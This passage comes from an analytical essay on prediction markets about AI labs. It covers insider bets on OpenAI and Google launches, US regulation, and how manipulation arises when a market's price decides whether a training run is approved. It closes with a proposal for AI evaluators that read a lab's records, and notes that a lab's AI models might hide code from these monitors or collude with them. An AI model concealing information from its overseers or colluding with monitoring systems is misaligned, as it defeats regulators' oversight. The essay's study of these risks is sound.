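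Polymarket also lists contracts on how the next Gemini model will score when it first appears on Arena. Polymarket Explorer's *Will the next Google Gemini model debut* showed one that had drawn 77 traders and about $21,000. These contracts resolve to "No" if Google releases no qualifying model by the end of 2026, according to the rules quoted in Polymarket Explorer's *Next Google Gemini Model*. An employee holding "No" would profit if the release were delayed past that date, however good the model was.

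A refund removes that temptation but can tempt an employee who expects to lose money to delay the release. Suppose an employee has bought the example contract at 59 cents and then learns that the score will be 40. The employee loses 19 cents per contract if the model comes out on time, but gets the 59 cents back if it misses the deadline and no other developer meets the condition.

### Suspicious bets on AI companies

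In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, The Information reported.

OpenAI later fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The same report cites Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Luck is a poor explanation for 13 such accounts at once, although a search for new accounts with large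 winning bets will always catch some people who were just lucky.

In the largest case, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer living in Switzerland with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May 2026. They allege in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, that the engineer used confidential data about Google's yearly list of popular searches to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. Dubach notes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account had also made more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0.

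These AI bets were about launches and company news, not test scores. Insiders may have avoided score contracts so far because the markets are small, and an insider can win only what other people are willing to stake.

Nobody knows how common insider trading is. In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports that long-shot bets (at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less) win 14% of the time across Polymarket and 25% of the time in political markets. The group treats this gap as a sign of insiders, but it is weak evidence at best. If political long shots typically cost 25 cents and long shots overall cost 14, both groups of bettors would only be breaking even.

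### Whether laboratory staff should trade

The argument for letting insiders trade is that the price can't reflect what they know if none of them may act on it. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason, claiming that their bets add a "signal". The argument is stronger for compute markets than for most others because so much of the evidence is secret. Insiders could also reduce confounding, since the price gap between a large and a small run is closer to the true effect of compute when traders know how good the developer is.

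Insiders profit at the expense of the people they trade with, who may stop trading. Suppose a contract pays one cent per point of a score that is equally likely to be 50 or 70. One trader in five knows the score, and the rest buy or sell at random. Someone who offers to trade with all of them has to sell at 62 cents and buy at 58 to break even, because an offer to buy makes it more likely that the score is 70, and an offer to sell makes 50 more likely. If half the traders know the score, the break-even prices are 65 and 55. An outsider whose research points to a score of 63 could make a cent per contract in the first market and nothing in the second. The insiders still move the price toward the true score, but the sponsor gets less of the outside research it wanted.

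Dubach summarises the financial columnist Matt Levine's view that insider trading is wrong because it is a kind of theft, not because it is unfair. Traders are supposed to know things that others don't, but an employee who bets on an unreleased score is using the employer's property. A laboratory that wants the price to reflect its results can publish them. Betting might also delay reporting inside the laboratory, since an engineer who finds a dangerous capability could make more money by trading before telling anyone.

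People who can influence the outcome seem to merit the strictest rules. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) mentions a way to pay forecasters that gives them no reason to cause an undesirable event, such as the delay of a product launch that employees have bet on. A sponsor that designs its own payments could use this method, but on an ordinary exchange, an employee can buy as many contracts as other people will sell. Ten thousand of the example contracts gain or lose $100 for each point of the score, so the 45-point difference between reasoning settings would be worth about $4,500.

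A market open only to a laboratory's own staff would capture much of their knowledge without taking money from the public. The laboratory could publish the price and ban anyone who chooses test settings or release dates from trading.

### The current rules

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, issued a warning on 25 February 2026. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains that trading can break exchange rules or federal law if the trader can directly or indirectly influence the event, or uses confidential information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. A laboratory could perhaps remove the breach of duty by permitting its staff to trade, but staff who can influence the event could still break the rules.

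In the Google case, the CFTC relies on the anti-fraud provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026) reports the agency's argument that event contracts are swaps because their value depends on events with economic consequences. A leading model's test score would probably count as such an event. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) adds that prosecutors stress the commercial value of the search data and Google's limits on who could see it. Unreleased benchmark results also have commercial value and restricted access. Debevoise also sees the case as a warning that trading from abroad offers no protection.

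Kalshi bars anyone with "any material, non-public information" from trading a contract on Tesla's quarterly production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* describes disciplinary cases that the exchange announced in April against three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns. A developer betting on its own model's score would be in much the same position as those candidates.

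Polymarket said in April that insider trading has "no place" on its platform. By August it had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department, according to *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026). The article also describes a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

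US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to spot a developer's staff on a regulated exchange, though not an employee who trades through a friend. The CFTC has also told exchanges to address the higher risk of manipulation before they list bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. A contract that depends on one company's release date carries a similar risk.

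Employers have been slower to act. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 companies in March and found that few had explicit rules. OpenAI, an exception, had recently banned its staff from betting on confidential information. Google had no comment.

For the example question, the exchange should exclude the benchmark's organiser, the evaluators, the three people who may have to settle the result, and the staff and contractors of any developer that could plausibly reach 10^28 FLOP. The price will then reflect less information, but outsiders will have more reason to trade.

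### When the price makes the decision

A regulator might approve a training run only if traders predict a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Traders then have to consider how the final price will affect their bets.

dynomight explains the problem with a bent coin. Suppose a trader thinks the coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 60%, which averages 40%. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents if the flip is certain to happen. Now suppose that the seller will first scan the coin, and will refund the price unless the scan shows at least a 50% chance of heads. The contract must then be worth at least 50 cents. With these three possibilities it is worth 60, because the bet stands only for the best coin. The trader's opinion of the coin hasn't changed.

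In dynomight's final version, a market replaces the scanner, and the flip happens only if the price closes above 50 cents. If other traders are well informed, a high closing price suggests that the coin is good. A trader should therefore bid more than 40 cents, although the effect is weaker than with a perfect scan.

For a dangerous-capability test, the bias makes the model look safer. Suppose scores of 20, 50 and 80 are equally likely, so the average is 50, and the regulator approves the run only if an inspection shows that the score will be below 40. Bets then stand only if the score will be 20, so the fair price is 20. That is the right forecast for an approved run, but a journalist who took it as a forecast for the run as planned would underestimate the average score by 30 points.

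If the regulator uses the price instead of an inspection, this bias may not be enough by itself to get a dangerous run approved. A reader of dynomight's post objected that the argument fails once a trader's own bet can tip the decision. Suppose the regulator approves the run if the price closes below 40, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will discover the true score before then and move the price to it. A trader who sells at 45 gains 25 cents if somebody discovers a score of 20, and otherwise normally gets a refund. Selling at 39 is much riskier, because the run then goes ahead if nobody discovers the score. The trader has a 90% chance of losing an average of 11 cents, having sold for 39 cents something worth 50 on average, and only about a 3% chance of gaining 19 cents.

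Traders would therefore push the price down toward 40, but would have no reason to push it lower without evidence. The price would be about ten points too low, but the regulator would still refuse the run, which is the right decision given what traders know. In general, the less likely traders think the decision maker is to choose an option, the more distorted its price is.

This defence depends on how much traders expect others to find out. If the chance of a discovery is 90% instead of 10%, selling at 39 without evidence loses 11 cents one time in ten and gains 19 cents three times in ten, so it is profitable on average. If no discovery follows, the price may still be below 40 at the close. A similar example from dynomight has two coins, and the exchange flips only the one with the higher price. One coin has a 60% chance of heads, and the other has a 59% chance of always landing heads and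 a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders who expect somebody to find out how the second coin always lands will pay more for it, although its overall chance of heads is slightly lower.

Traders have more reason to bid honestly as the market's close approaches, because less time remains for a discovery. dynomight agrees that this holds for a trader who knows nobody will trade afterwards, but worries that everyone will wait until the last second.

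The refund also weakens the incentive to correct the price. If the price is 39 and the fair value is 50, an honest trader can profit by buying, but only if the price stays below 40. A purchase that takes the price over the cut-off stops the run, so trades are refunded and the trader makes no profit.

### A laboratory with money at stake

A developer that wants its run approved can exploit that gap. Suppose the regulator's contract pays $1 if a model scores at least 60 on the dangerous test, and the regulator approves the run if the price closes below 20 cents. Traders think the chance of such a score is 30%, and an automated market maker with b set at $10,000 quotes the price. The developer can push the price down to 19 cents by betting about $4,570 against a high score. If the run goes ahead, the developer loses about $350 on average by the traders' estimate, which is negligible beside the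 cost of a run at 10^28 FLOP.

Other traders can profit by pushing the price up to just under 20 cents, and that profit doesn't depend on getting the run refused. The cost of manipulation rises only in proportion to the subsidy. With b at $10 million, the developer would have to risk about $4.6 million and would lose $350,000 on average, while the sponsor could lose up to $6.9 million.

Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether traders with an outside interest in the result can manipulate a market. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) cites one experiment in which manipulators failed to distort prices and another in which they misled people who relied on the prices. It also cites an argument that observers can spot manipulation from the pattern of trades. If so, a regulator would have reason to look at more than the closing price.

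### What the theorems require

Traders may have a reason to mislead a decision maker even if they have no stake in the decision. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to formalise this problem. In their model, an expert reports each option's chance of success, and the decision maker always picks the option with the highest reported chance. They proved that no payment rule can strictly reward honesty about every option, because nobody tests the reports on rejected options. Chen and Kash describe these results.

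With a single expert, the decision maker can at least get an honest report on the chosen option. If the expert gives that option a chance p, one suitable rule is

> payment if it succeeds = 2p − p²
>
> payment if it fails = −p²

An honest expert earns p² on average, which is 0.64 for an option with an 80% chance of success and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance. An expert who steers the decision maker to the worse option therefore earns less.

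This fails in a market, where each trader earns money for improving on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader corrects only A's price, the manager still hires B, the exchange cancels the bet on A, and the trader earns nothing. The trader does better by also pushing B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A, so the trader gets paid for the correction and the exchange cancels the dishonest bet on B. With a logarithmic market maker and b set to $100, the trader earns about $2.16 on average.

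Othman and Sandholm showed that no sequential payment rule can prevent such manipulation when the decision maker always picks the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues showed more generally that every option must keep some chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly reject, any given report will earn both of them the same amount on average, so the payments can't lead them to report different beliefs.

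If every option has some chance of being chosen, dividing payments by the chosen option's chance restores the incentive to be honest, as described earlier for random audits. The theorem assumes that traders are risk neutral, consider one trade at a time, and care which option is chosen only because it affects their payment. A developer betting on its own training run violates the last assumption. The sponsor's possible loss also grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero.

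A small random element in the decision is worth accepting to get honest forecasts when the choice is between two harmless training methods. But if the decision concerns dangerous capabilities, the regulator must sometimes approve a run that traders consider too dangerous, which no responsible agency would want to promise.

### An experiment with two urns

Teschner and colleagues tested how much people manipulate such markets in practice. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and excluded nearly half of them for failing a quiz on the rules. Each participant saw two urns of 100 balls, each containing either 32 or 68 black balls, and knew the true numbers. A computer's goal was to draw a black ball, but it wasn't given these numbers. The participant traded in two markets, one on each urn, against an automated market maker. There were eight rounds, and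 the average payment was $2.49.

The researchers compared four ways of using the prices. The table's third column shows how often the worse urn ended with the higher price, and the last column shows how often the computer then drew from the wrong urn.

| How the computer chose | Participants | Prices favoured the wrong urn | Computer chose the wrong urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
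| At random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Usually the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Participants manipulated prices when it paid to do so. In those rounds, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and almost 6 points higher when the prices influenced the choice. One might have expected a larger effect, since manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average. Most wrong prices had some other cause, because the error rate was 17.4% even when nobody could gain by lying.

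Adding randomness didn't reduce manipulation, and it led to many more wrong choices. But the theorem also requires payments to be scaled by the chance that the computer would choose each urn, and the markets apparently didn't do this. The result is therefore evidence only against adding randomness without this scaling.

In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, under either the random rule or the rule that always followed the higher price. Pricing error did not differ significantly between the two groups. The estimated difference was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −10 to 9, which includes the effect found with one trader. The researchers' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation is therefore too strong.

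The participants also had only a few dollars at stake and no interest in which urn the computer chose. The experiment is mildly reassuring about ordinary traders, but a regulator can't infer from it what a company would do to protect a training run worth billions.

### AI forecasters inside the laboratory

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes getting inside information without a public market. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would build several forecasting systems from leading AI models. These systems would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a laboratory continued its current or planned work.

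In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people within a year of that date, where access to the model was a substantial cause. If the forecast probability crossed a set level, the regulator would pause development and conduct an audit. Development would resume once the forecast probability of an incident if it resumed had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck suggests that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would clearly justify immediate action, but leaves the threshold for later work.

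The proposal differs from a public market in several ways:

| | Public market | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Public evidence, plus whatever insiders reveal by trading | Code, training runs and research notes |
| Secrecy | Anyone can see the price | Only probabilities leave the secure site, with sealed explanations for the regulator |
| Manipulation | Bets that move the price, or changes to the test or release date | Hidden or misleading records, or collusion between AI systems |
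| Cost of a new question | Needs traders and a subsidy | Low once the system exists |

The evaluators should have a large information advantage over outside traders. They could read the small test runs that lead a developer to choose a large one, while traders can only guess at them. They could also update their forecasts daily on questions too obscure for anyone to trade.

Keeping the laboratories' work secret is harder. Abaluck would run the evaluators on secure machines with no outgoing network connection, since a laboratory won't want a rival's model reading its code over the internet. Even so, a published probability can reveal a laboratory's progress. If the forecast for one company doubled overnight, its competitors would know it had probably made a breakthrough. The regulator could delay publication or combine the laboratories' forecasts into one figure.

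The evaluators remove the need to stop insiders from betting, but a laboratory that fears a pause still has reason to deceive them. Staff might keep the most worrying results out of their notes. Abaluck recommends audits and heavy penalties for deliberate concealment, including criminal charges. The laboratory's AI models might also hide code from the evaluators or collude with them, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent the hiding. Proposed safeguards against collusion include using models from different sources and not telling laboratories which ones. These would make bribery or coordination harder but might not help much if the models share a flaw from similar training.

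The most important forecasts are hard to check in either system. If a high probability triggers a pause, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Only forecasts low enough to let work continue get tested. If forecasters aren't paid for accuracy, they have no reason to manipulate the decision for profit, but the forecasts that trigger a pause still go untested. Abaluck also acknowledges that a regulator wants to know how each possible measure would change the risk. But a forecast for a release without safeguards may partly reflect the kind of company that would skip them.

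In June, Abaluck judged the best AI forecasters to be about as good as the public and still worse than superforecasters. Disputed ForecastBench results from July suggest that they have since caught up with superforecasters. No one has tested whether access to a laboratory's records would make AI forecasters much better. Abaluck's first suggested trial is to have evaluators predict release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, then see whether they beat public forecasts.

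A market like the one in the example question could provide the public forecast for that trial, as long as no regulator uses its price to approve runs. If evaluators with access to every training record can't predict a test score better than outsiders can, there is little reason to trust their estimates of rarer and more dangerous events.
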